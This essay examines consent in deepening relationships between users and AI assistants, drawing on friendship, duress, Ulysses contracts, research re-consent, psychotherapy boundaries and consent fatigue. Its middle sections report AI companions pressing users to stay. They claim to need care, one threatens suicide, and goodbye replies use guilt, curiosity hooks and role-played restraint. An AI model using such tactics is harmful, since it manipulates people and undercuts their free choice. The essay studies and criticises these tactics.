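People usually become friends without explicitly agreeing to. Suppose a colleague started out driving Denise to the warehouse and, over a year, became the person she told about her marriage. He would remember what she said and think about it when they next met. Neither of them would have decided on this, and if he had asked whether she accepted his expanded role, he might have spoiled the friendship. If neither friend wrongs the other when a friendship deepens this way, it seems odd to think that an assistant wrongs a user when their relationship deepens in the same way.

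Much of this objection is right. People need consent only for acts that would otherwise wrong someone or breach a norm. A colleague who listens kindly does neither, and neither does an assistant that replies kindly at midnight. But friends can go without asking for consent partly because they have other protections, and Denise lacks most of these with her assistant.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, identifies some of them. In an ordinary friendship, each friend's contribution is their own, and no outsider can rewrite how either behaves or replace one of them while the friendship appears to continue. Denise could confront the colleague if he became dismissive, and he would have to answer for it. If the assistant became dismissive after an update, she could complain to it, but the people who made the decision would not be in the conversation.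 Lange concludes that it is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, to design products that cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship while the provider keeps the power to revise that relationship unilaterally.

Friends also take risks with each other. The colleague would probably confide in Denise too, and he would care what she thought of him, so both would have a reason to go slowly. People in relationships with AI companions often like not having this shared risk. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which describes the experiences of young adults, called the relationship "mostly one-sided", and another said there was no need to worry that the AI might think badly of them. Not having that worry helps someone who is ashamed of a quarrel about money, but it also removes one of the ordinary reasons to hold back.

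The colleague had no commercial reason to deepen the friendship. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed sixteen people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary study. Participants' companions escalated the relationship, claimed to need care and coaxed them to keep talking. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study cannot show how often this happens, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. It also cannot show whether a general assistant would do this to Denise, because the products were designed for romance. But it does show that a product's design, as well as the person's choices, may help deepen a relationship.

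This reply to the friendship objection has limits. Hairdressers and therapists also earn money from people who confide in them, and some human friendships are very one-sided. Consent also wouldn't solve the problem Lange describes, because the provider would have the same power over the assistant after Denise said yes. The reply shows only that when a provider stores what she says, uses it elsewhere and profits from her return, it can't skip asking for consent just because a friend could. The comparison with friendship is still a good defence of the nightly conversations themselves.

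### Agreeing to more when already attached

Suppose instead that in August the assistant tells Denise what has changed and asks whether she wants to continue, perhaps with a voice and a longer memory. She says yes. A critic might say that her yes does not count as consent, because she is attached to the assistant, would be hurt by losing it and so cannot freely refuse.

The prospect of hurt does not by itself make consent invalid. If it did, nobody in love could validly agree to marry. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) compares two ways an unwelcome guest might get into a club's VIP area. In one, he says he will take his business elsewhere if the owner refuses, which would cost the club $1,000. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours if she refuses, which would cost the club the same amount. The owner is under equal financial pressure in both cases and acts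 just as voluntarily, but only the threat of slander makes her consent invalid, so the amount of pressure cannot explain the difference.

Dougherty's explanation is the Complaint Principle, which holds that consent is normally invalid when (1) a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, (2) she has a legitimate complaint against this, and (3) her complaint concerns how the penalty affects her incentives. The exception is when the person receiving consent cannot control the threat and she sincerely asks them to act for her. Dougherty sets no minimum size for the penalty, so even mild pressure can invalidate consent if it is wrongful. The person asking for consent also need not intend the pressure. If someone is known to smash the glasses of people who refuse him, their consent is invalid whatever he intends.

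Attachment alone does not meet these conditions. Dougherty mentions a person who is heartbroken when their crush pairs up with someone else, though normally nobody has wronged them. Denise may be sad in the same way to stop the nightly talks, but her sadness gives her no grounds for complaint.

The case would be different if the provider penalized her for refusing. The assistant might turn cold when she declined, or the provider might cut off her email help unless she accepted the longer memory of her private life. She could reasonably complain about the coldness, and perhaps about the bundling if the provider had no good reason for it.

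In an intermediate case, the provider helped to produce the attachment and then asks politely for consent. The trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that providers can produce such attachment. Dougherty's principle does not settle the case, because it concerns penalties at the time of refusal and not how the person came to fear the loss. The best guide seems to be how the provider won the attachment. A pupil has no complaint if a teacher earns loyalty by teaching well. Likewise, if Denise is attached because the advice was useful, her yes counts as much as anyone's. If the assistant falsely told her that it needed her, she has been misled about part of what she would lose by refusing, and the provider should not benefit from that.

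### What companion apps say at goodbye

A good time to look for pressure from the asking party is when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose to more than half in the longest conversations.

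They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be manipulative. The rates were 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which brings the average across all six to about 31%.

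The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The apps sent these replies after four exchanges with a new user, so the tactics were not limited to long relationships.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for fifteen minutes to a chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

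| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
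| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint worked by making people curious, and anger led some people to write back in protest. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. In about three-quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite, even when the chatbot had told them they could not leave.

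The hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A provider that tracked only usage and cancellations would have good reason to keep it. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

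This is good evidence that a chatbot's reply can change what people do just after they have tried to stop, but not that they would agree to a larger change. The largest effect was little more than a minute, and the participants were chatting for pay with a companion they had just met. De Freitas and colleagues did not study general-purpose assistants, and they do not know whether the apps' makers intended the replies or the models picked them up in training. For consent, the timing of the replies matters more than their origin. If Denise says she wants to stop talking about her marriage, and the assistant replies that there is something it has been meaning to tell her, a yes in the next minute is poor evidence of what she wants.

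### Tying oneself to the mast

Denise might have protected herself by setting a limit earlier. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In what psychiatrists call a "Ulysses contract," someone with recurring mania, for example, asks them in advance to treat her during an episode even if she then refuses. In February, Denise could have told the assistant to help only with job applications and to turn her away if she began to confide in it.

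The question of whether such an instruction should still bind her in August resembles a dispute about dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease she might get after developing dementia. Dworkin distinguishes people's interest in enjoyable experiences from their interest in living by their own convictions about what makes a life good. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form or revise such convictions. Dworkin concludes that respecting her autonomy means following the document, even though she is happy.

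The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She thinks Margo's present interest in continuing a life she enjoys should count for more than Dworkin allows. People who write such documents often know little about what the illness will be like, and they cannot reconsider once they are ill. Dresser also doubts that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their life a coherent shape.

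Unlike Margo, Denise can still reconsider. Dworkin gives authority to the earlier wishes because the later person has lost the capacity to replace them, so his argument does not let Denise's wishes in February override her wishes in August. Dresser's worry about foresight is, if anything, stronger here, since in February Denise did not know that she would want someone to talk to. A permanent ban therefore looks hard to defend, but a delay is easier. Denise could set a limit that she can ask to lift at any time, with the change taking effect the following afternoon. That would protect her from a decision made at midnight without binding her to one she made when she knew less.

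Even a delay needs someone to enforce it. Ulysses's crew could not hear the song and gained nothing by untying him. The provider controls Denise's delay and may earn more if she cancels it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). On the usual theory of rational choice, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for her, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

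expected value of a choice = Σ P(outcome) × V(outcome)

Paul argues that a person cannot know what some experiences are like until she has them, and that having them may change what she values. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted is delighted, but they now have a vampire's tastes, so a human being cannot rely on their delight when deciding whether to join them.

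If Denise says in August that she would never go back, that may be partly because the relationship has changed her. Her approval therefore doesn't prove that the change was good for her, nor would any distaste she might have felt in January, before she had tried it, prove that it was bad. Paul's problem is milder for Denise than for the vampire, since she has confided in people before and can stop for a week to compare. That favours changes she can try and then reverse. If a provider makes a wider role easy to start but hard to end, she loses the best evidence she could have about whether she wants it.

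### The charge of paternalism

Some people will find this suspicion of Denise's yes insulting. She is a competent adult who found something that helped. People make many serious decisions out of attachment, such as staying in a marriage or moving home to look after a parent, and nobody asks them to prove that they could bear to choose otherwise. A rule that discounts the consent of attached users would give the least weight to the users who value the relationship most. It might also take the assistant away from Denise and leave her with nobody to talk to at midnight, when her sister is unavailable.

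This is a convincing objection to treating attached users as incapable of consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that one may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall in the river. Once he knows that the bridge is dangerous, though not certain to collapse, the decision is his. By that standard, someone may interrupt Denise to make sure she knows what the assistant now does and what the provider keeps. If she understands and wants to go on, her attachment is no reason to overrule her.

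The charge is much weaker against rules that restrict whoever is asking. The only option that a ban on guilt-inducing replies to a refusal might take from Denise is having an assistant that pleads with her. The rules of psychotherapy similarly restrict what a therapist may do when a client becomes dependent, and leave the client free to decide.

Respect for Denise and suspicion of the provider can still conflict. Suppose she learns that the provider made the assistant warm to bring users back, thinks about it for a week, and then says she wants to keep the warmth anyway. The provider may have wronged her in how it won her attachment, and she may be entitled to complain. But if the assistant did not plead and she would have lost nothing but the warmth by refusing, it would be disrespectful not to treat her answer as consent.

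## Continuing consent in medicine, research and psychotherapy

Denise's considered consent in August may not remain valid indefinitely. By the following summer, the assistant may have new features, her marriage may have changed, and she may have forgotten much of what she agreed to. Researchers, doctors and psychotherapists often work with the same person for years, and each profession has rules about what its members must do after the person first consents.

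### New findings in a long study

Most federally funded research on people in the US must follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. Where appropriate, researchers must state in the consent form that they will tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. In *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, concludes that researchers have a duty to deliver this information as well as to promise it.

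SACHRP reserves the word "re-consent" for a complete new consent process that replaces the first one. Researchers can often tell participants about a change without asking them to consent again, by adding a page to the consent form, sending an information sheet or talking to them, and participants then have a chance to reconsider. The institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that oversees the study, decides what the change calls for, and SACHRP advises boards to choose the least burdensome method that suits the case. Sometimes a participant who hears about the change and keeps coming to appointments may show continuing consent by doing so. This is closer to Simmons's board meeting than Denise's nightly returns were, because someone has first told the participant what changed.

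People may need information even when their consent is not required. Some trials have a waiver of consent. In *New Podcast Episode Addresses Keeping Participants Informed in Trials* (2025), Pearl O'Rourke and Dave Wendler observe that ethics committees often assume researchers do not have to tell participants in these trials anything.

In an appendix on previously enrolled subjects, SACHRP lists changes it thinks participants should hear about, including new or larger risks, smaller expected benefits, heavier burdens and unexpected problems such as a data breach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar examples in its 2023 guidance, such as a side effect that proves more common than described in the consent form, or another treatment that becomes available during the trial. Neither body thinks participants need to hear that a study is recruiting more people.

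Wendler and Rackoff (2002), in *Consent for Continuing Research Participation*, hold that a person's first consent stays valid unless the study, the person's clinical state or their personal situation changes materially. In *Re-consenting human subjects* (2009), the bioethicist David Resnik also ties re-consent to significant changes. The University of Pittsburgh's *When is Reconsent Necessary?* tells researchers that participants need not sign a new form every year, though a new conflict of interest in the research team might be a reason to ask for consent again.

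By these standards, Denise's new job in July was a good reason to ask for her consent again, because she had set the assistant up to help her find one. A decision to use her past chats to choose ads would be another, since it would give the provider a new interest in what she says. But the nightly conversations might never have prompted anyone to ask. An IRB can recognise a material change because it can compare each amendment with the protocol, the written plan of the study. In January, nobody wrote down what Denise's assistant was for, and each night in August was much like the one before.

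### What happened when studies asked again

*Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, by Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, reviews evidence on re-consent in long-running health studies. They found too few comparable studies for a systematic analysis, but most people in the cases they describe agreed to the new use of their samples or data.

| Study | New use | People asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK study of ageing | Uses that the first consent had not explained well | 224 | 88% agreed |
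| UK prostate cancer study, one site | Research on any disease, where the first consent covered cancer | 313 | 86% agreed |
| US study, Adult Changes in Thought | Deposit in a federal genetic database | 1,340 | 86% agreed, 11% declined |
| MONICA heart study | Genetic research on stored blood | 1,409 | 93% agreed to academic research, 91% to commercial |
| HUNT 2, Norway | Genetic research added to a health survey | 61,426 | 1.9% withdrew |

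Asking still mattered for the 152 people who declined in the American study, because their data would otherwise have gone into a database where they did not want it. The figures may also depend on how researchers treat people who do not reply. The Norwegian figure is for people who withdrew, which suggests that anyone who ignored the letter stayed in, whereas MONICA lost people who did not reply. Wallace and colleagues also wonder whether people agree partly because they appreciate being asked.

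People have mixed feelings about being asked to consent again. In one survey of cancer patients, 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, and 51.7% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so at least about a tenth must have thought both. In the American study, 90% thought it important that researchers had asked them, and 67% disagreed with the idea of only being notified. Most of the 24 people interviewed for *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* wanted a better first consent, with a menu of choices. Participants also saw re-consent as a way to renew the basis for cooperating with researchers.

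In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, a survey of 5,086 people, 39.0% wanted researchers to ask them about every new project and only 17.7% wanted to decide once. Answers about hypothetical studies are less reliable than real decisions, however, and Wallace and colleagues note that people tend to be more restrictive in them.

### Broad and dynamic consent

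Many biobanks use broad consent, under which participants agree once to a general kind of future research and an ethics committee or similar body decides which studies fall within it. Under dynamic consent, which Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015) set out in *Dynamic consent*, participants use an online interface to follow what happens to their samples and data and to adjust their choices. A participant who objects to one kind of research can refuse it without leaving the biobank, and Kaye and colleagues think fewer people may leave as a result.

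An assistant's settings page works in a similar way, since a user can switch off its memory or email access at any time, but the experience of biobanks suggests that few people will.

For *Evaluation of CTRL*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) offered an interface called CTRL to people in an Australian study of inherited heart disease. Of about 600 people in the study, 91 registered. Of the 86 with usage data, 67 logged in only once. Nobody came back to change a choice between March 2020 and July 2022. Among participants, 82.4% let universities reuse their samples and data, but only 45.1% let companies do so. Nearly two-thirds asked for a notice whenever researchers shared their data. Fifty of them received at least one during the study, and none logged back in afterwards.

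The CHRIS study in northern Italy made dynamic consent part of enrolment, so every participant used it at least once. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that 22 of its 13,393 participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. The median delay was 18 days, so the changes look more like second thoughts about the original decision than responses to anything the study did later. Participants who answered a survey still valued the option to change their minds.

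People's wishes may be this stable. *Sustained agreement rates in the longitudinal assessment of lupus patients* reports that only one patient withdrew from a biobank that used broad consent. But it contrasts this with a survey at a large DNA biobank, which concluded that participants' preferences may change over time. If preferences do change, people who never open the interface leave in place old choices that they might now reject. Either way, the fact that Denise could have opened her settings in July is poor evidence that she reconsidered anything.

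Neither project found that its requests wore people out. Haas and colleagues looked for consent fatigue, which they define as the burden of continuing contact and repeated decisions. More than 90% of the people who registered completed every step, and nobody asked for less contact. But people who dislike such requests were more likely to be among the 500 or so who never registered, and the researchers took care to contact people rarely. Mascalzoni and colleagues say that CHRIS follows participants' preferences about how often to be contacted. These results are reassuring about occasional requests but provide little evidence about frequent ones. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises the worry that consent stops being valid once it becomes routine.

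The gain in autonomy is also uncertain. Haas and colleagues found no difference between users and non-users of CTRL in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge, although too few people answered the surveys for the result to be conclusive. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* questions whether dynamic consent gives people as much autonomy as asking them about each study. A working group on brain organoids (small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from human cells) decided that the evidence for dynamic consent was not yet strong enough to recommend it widely. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, the group also worried that researchers would avoid cell lines whose donors might change their minds.

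### How much people understand, and for how long

Consent is worth less if the person does not understand what they are agreeing to. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015), Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75% that taking part was voluntary. Only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation, the assignment of treatments by chance. Understanding had not improved over thirty years. In *The reality of informed consent* (2021), Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies and found a similar pattern. Participants understood their freedom to leave comparatively well, but had a poor understanding of placebos, randomisation and risks.

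People also forget. Prentice, Appelbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Maintaining Informed Consent Validity during Lengthy Research Protocols*, cite studies in which patients retained little about the risks, procedures or purpose of the research they were in. Some were unsure whether they were in a research study at all. A tenant who forgets the terms of a lease is still bound by it, but Prentice and colleagues think research is different, because participants have to keep judging whether to stay. They argue that participants should go on knowing six things:

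- that they are taking part in research;
- that they may stop at any time;
- that stopping will not affect their ordinary care;
- what the research is for;
- what its risks are;
- how treatment in a study differs from treatment that a doctor chooses for them.

Prentice and colleagues turned this list into a short seven-question interview. If a participant gets an answer wrong, the interviewer explains the point again. Only someone who still cannot understand it may need another person's authorisation or have to leave the study. In an informal test with 11 patients who had schizophrenia, staff mostly agreed on how to score answers about risks and the right to withdraw, but agreed much less on answers about the study's purpose and how it differed from ordinary care.

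Much of the list would suit Denise. She probably knows that she can stop, but she is less likely to remember in August everything she let the assistant store in February, or to know whether she could end the nightly conversations and keep the help with her email.

*Interventions to improve research participants' understanding in informed consent for research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviewed 42 trials. Only 3 of 12 multimedia presentations and 6 of 15 improved consent forms helped significantly. Longer conversations helped in 3 of 5 trials and showed a trend in the same direction in the other two. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes raised scores in all five trials that tried it, though some participants may merely have memorised the answers. Nishimura and colleagues (2013) pooled later trials with earlier ones and found that longer conversations raised understanding by about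 half a standard deviation. Better forms raised it by 1.73 standard deviations, which is so large that it is hard to take at face value.

Studies of consent to medical and surgical procedures favour methods that require patients to respond. Glaser and colleagues (2020) found significant improvement in patients' understanding in 6 of 14 tests of written materials, 11 of 13 tests of interactive digital tools, and all 3 tests of a conversation in which patients answered questions or explained the procedure back. According to another paper titled *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017), the Harvard Personal Genome Project, which publishes its volunteers' genomes, goes further by requiring them to pass an online exam before they may consent.

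It would be unreasonable to require a test of understanding before helping someone with commas. But an assistant can easily explain a change, ask what the user understood and correct any misunderstanding, so its provider has less excuse than a busy hospital for relying on a form.

### Treatment that lasts for years

A person whose kidneys have failed may spend about four hours on a dialysis machine, three times a week, for the rest of their life. Staff don't repeat the full consent discussion at each session. When the patient sits down and holds out an arm, the nurse reasonably takes this as permission for that day's treatment, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient still wants to stay on dialysis.

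Patients can keep attending dialysis while regretting that they started it. In a Canadian survey by Sara Davison (2010), 61% of patients regretted their decision to start. Saeed and colleagues (2020), in *Dialysis Regret*, found regret in 21% of about 400 American patients, and it was more common among those who had chosen dialysis to please a doctor or their family. Regret is not the same as wanting to stop, since for many of these patients stopping would mean death within weeks, but someone should ask them whether they want to continue.

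The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* (2020) to have clear arrangements for reviewing decisions about continuing treatment. When nobody can tell whether dialysis will help, the Renal Physicians Association, an American body, recommends a time-limited trial, in which doctor and patient agree before treatment starts on a date when they will decide whether to continue. The patient then does not have to find the courage to raise the subject or worry about seeming ungrateful. She also decides with some experience of the treatment, which eases L. A. Paul's problem that people cannot know beforehand what some changes will be like.

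Denise could have tried the nightly conversations on the same terms, with a date in July for deciding whether to continue. But she would have had to notice in June that something had started, when it was only a few lines after a bad interview.

### When a person cannot put it into words

People with dementia gradually lose the ability to have this kind of discussion. Someone else, usually a relative, must then give legal consent. *Assent Is Not Just for Children* (2022) argues for seeking the person's own agreement as well, citing the Belmont Report, a founding statement of American research ethics, in support. If a woman is frightened of a scan, a relative's consent should not be enough to go ahead with it.

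The nurse and researcher Jan Dewing described how to check for consent throughout a study in *Participatory research: a method for process consent with persons who have dementia* (2007). Before starting, the researcher learns from people who know the participant well how she usually shows contentment or distress, and finds out what kinds of decision she can still make. The researcher then seeks her initial consent in whatever form suits her, and watches throughout for signs that she is still willing. If she grows restless, turns away or stops responding, the researcher pauses or ends the session, even if she agreed an hour earlier. The researcher also tells staff or family about anything that seems to have upset her.

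This method depends heavily on interpretation. A restless person may be cold or need the toilet, and a calm one may have given up. Repeated checks help, as does involving people who knew the participant before the research began.

Denise can say what she wants, so nobody should infer it from her behaviour instead of asking. The method is still instructive because researchers who follow it take signs of unwillingness as enough reason to stop, but do not take signs of contentment as permission to start something new. A provider that made the assistant warmer because of Denise's midnight visits would be treating her behaviour as permission.

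### When a therapist's role changes

Psychotherapy is the closest of the three professions to what Denise does at midnight. The American Psychological Association's 2017 Ethics Code requires psychologists to explain the nature and likely course of therapy, the fees and the limits of confidentiality as early as is feasible. They must normally discuss confidentiality at the start and again as new circumstances warrant. A client who came for help with insomnia and now wants to talk about an affair may need that second discussion, because she may not have wondered in the first week who else could see the notes.

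The code also has a rule on multiple relationships, which include a psychologist taking on another role with a client, such as business partner. A psychologist must not enter a multiple relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their work or risk exploiting or harming the client. Other multiple relationships are not unethical, which matters in small towns where the only psychologist may also be a client's neighbour.

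The same rule applies when a potentially harmful multiple relationship has arisen because of unforeseen factors. The psychologist must take reasonable steps to resolve it, with due regard for the client's interests. Suppose a psychologist had agreed to one favour after another until he was both answering Denise's landlord and discussing her marriage with her. He could not defend himself by pointing out that nobody had planned it, or that she had asked for each favour.

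In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), the psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard call a departure from the therapist's usual role a "boundary crossing", a neutral term, and reserve "boundary violation" for a crossing that harms the patient. A therapist who drives a stranded patient home in a snowstorm has crossed a boundary and probably done some good. But crossings can build up, and Gutheil and Gabbard describe a common path to sexual misconduct that begins when therapist and patient switch to first names. Personal conversation then intrudes on the sessions, followed by pats on the shoulder and hugs, meetings outside the office, and lunch and dinner. Each step goes only a little further than the one before, and many therapists take one or two of the early steps and stop there.

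The therapist, not the client, has to notice the shift and raise it, even if the client began it and enjoys it. She came for help, may be attached to the therapist and afraid of losing him, and has probably never seen how these situations develop, whereas he is trained to recognise them. For some changes her agreement makes no difference, since the code forbids sex with a current client. Psychologists must also end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, so one who had taken Denise on only to help her through a job search would have had to raise the question in July.

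Some therapists think their profession has become too anxious about boundaries. The psychologist Arnold Lazarus argued in 1994 that rigid rules can make therapists cold and therapy less effective. His warning also applies to assistants. If the assistant had answered Denise's first lines about the quarrel with a notice about its role, it would have respected a boundary but let her down. A good therapist can usually respond to what a client has said before discussing the therapist's role.

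### What an AI provider could borrow, and what it lacks

The triggers for renewing consent in these fields apply fairly well to AI assistants. For Denise, a material change might be a new kind of information in the assistant's memory, a new group of people receiving its emails, or the end of the job search she first used it for. The provider would need a record of the original arrangement. Researchers have the protocol for this and therapists have their notes, but an assistant with a memory could keep such a record more easily than either.

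The duty to speak first should also apply to the provider of an AI assistant, which knows what the assistant stores and can tell when the pattern of use has changed. If the provider relies on a settings page, users have to notice the change themselves, and they are the least likely to do so.

People should be able to withdraw consent easily, and European data protection law already requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026). *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, which explains this rule, finds that the law gives little guidance on what should happen to data already shared with others or used to train a model. Under the FDA's sensible approach, researchers must also explain beforehand, where it matters, what will follow if a participant withdraws. When someone withdraws, the researchers should ask whether she wants to leave the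 study entirely or only stop the treatment and let them keep following her health. Denise could likewise stop talking about her marriage without having to take back her correspondence.

In FDA-regulated drug and device trials, data collected before a participant withdraws must remain in the study's records, because removing them could distort the results and endanger later patients. This rule should not extend to AI assistants, because no comparable reason would justify keeping what Denise said about her husband.

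The professions also have outsiders who can overrule the person asking for consent. An IRB can overrule a researcher on whether a change is material, whereas Denise's provider can settle that kind of question by itself. A therapist who exploits a client can lose their licence, and one who is uneasy about a case can take it to a supervisor. These checks sometimes fail or are set aside for convenience. When the genetic testing company 23andMe published research in *PLOS Genetics*, the journal's editors decided not to make it get new consent from 3,000 participants, because contacting them all seemed impractical. They did get the company to agree to change its consent process for the future.

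Professionals also have a stake in whether people agree to continue. The designers of CHRIS openly hoped that dynamic consent would help to keep people in the study, and a therapist in private practice loses income when a client leaves. But a therapist has a limited number of hours and can often fill an empty one, while an AI provider can always serve one more user and has no waiting list of other people who need the time.

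A provider could set up an ethics committee to review its general rules for asking for consent, much as an IRB reviews a research protocol. Supervision would be harder to copy. Supervisors hear about a therapist's sessions, which is how they notice that the therapist has become too close to a client, and a supervisor for Denise's assistant would have to read the messages she wrote at midnight.

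## What happens when people are asked too often

The biobanks that found no consent fatigue rarely contacted people. An assistant that asks before every email could ask Denise more questions in a week than a biobank asks a donor in years. After connecting her email in April, she approved each draft for two weeks. She consented each time if she was reading the drafts, but if by the second week she was tapping yes to clear the screen, the assistant was in effect already sending email on its own, even though the setting required her approval.

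Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. The usual explanation is that a person forms a mental model of the signal at the first encounter, and the brain compares each later signal with that model. When the two match, the person pays less attention without choosing to. The response partly recovers after a break from the signal. The standard definition, which *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles, so the popular word "fatigue" is a little misleading. Habituation can also spread to new signals. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may disregard a warning they have never seen because it looks like ones they have.

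A quick yes can have other causes. Denise may not understand the question, may not care about the answer, or may think the assistant will stop working if she says no. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Asking less often should reduce habituation, but it won't help someone who doesn't understand the question. Someone who believes she has no alternative needs to be able to refuse and still get help with her email. A quick yes is a good answer if it comes from someone who understands the question and doesn't mind either way.

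### Security warnings on phones

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues came close to isolating habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first scanned 15 people's brains on five consecutive days while showing them pictures of security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell as the same warnings reappeared, and partly recovered overnight. It fell less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Brain scans cannot show whether people obey a warning, so the researchers then ran a field experiment on phones.

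For three weeks, 102 students visited an app store each weekday to install and rank three of the ten apps on offer. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time and selling browsing data. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on which permissions to refuse. They could always pick a different app. On average, they saw fewer than five permission warnings a day.

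At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning in the fixed design lowered the odds of refusal by nearly 3%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, though that estimate was imprecise.

Habituation probably caused a good part of this fall. Refusals fell much less among students who saw the changing warnings, though they had the same chance to learn that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Some students may still have sensibly concluded from this that the warnings were false alarms. Ignorance, indifference and lack of choice cannot easily explain the fall, because the students had passed the quiz, had other apps to choose from, and at the end rated their concern about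 the risky permissions at 6 out of 7.

### Cookie banners and unread terms

Cookie banners ask visitors whether a website may store small files on their device, often to track them for advertising. The best-known experiments on these banners mostly study their design, although people commonly cite the banners as a case of repetition ruining consent.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different cookie banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. One type let visitors choose which categories to allow. Among visitors who made a choice, 0.16% accepted every category when all the boxes started empty, and 83.55% did so when all the boxes started ticked. Both groups had presumably seen about as many banners elsewhere, so repetition can't explain the difference, but it may help explain why so many people in both groups left the boxes as they were.

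A follow-up survey drew only 110 answers, but it shows that similar behaviour can have many causes. Of the 61 people who had clicked on the banner, 44 said that it annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 clicked out of habit (they could give more than one reason). Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had never noticed the banner, nine thought that clicking would have no effect, six didn't care, and two did not know what cookies were or what data the question was about.

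For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues showed consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States during their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 17 of 1,280 answers allowed a particular selection of purposes or companies. The researchers could not tell whether people were unable to make such detailed choices, uninterested in them, or tired of the question. They also checked 680 popular British websites and judged that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

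People also agree without reading when a company asks for the first time. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service included a clause handing over the user's first-born child, and Fortune (2016) reported that 98% missed such "gotcha" clauses. In a later experiment with people over 50, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another spare organ. None of these people had seen the network's terms before, although they may have learned to skip terms after years of similar screens. Anyone who noticed one of these clauses could also reasonably have assumed that no court would enforce it.

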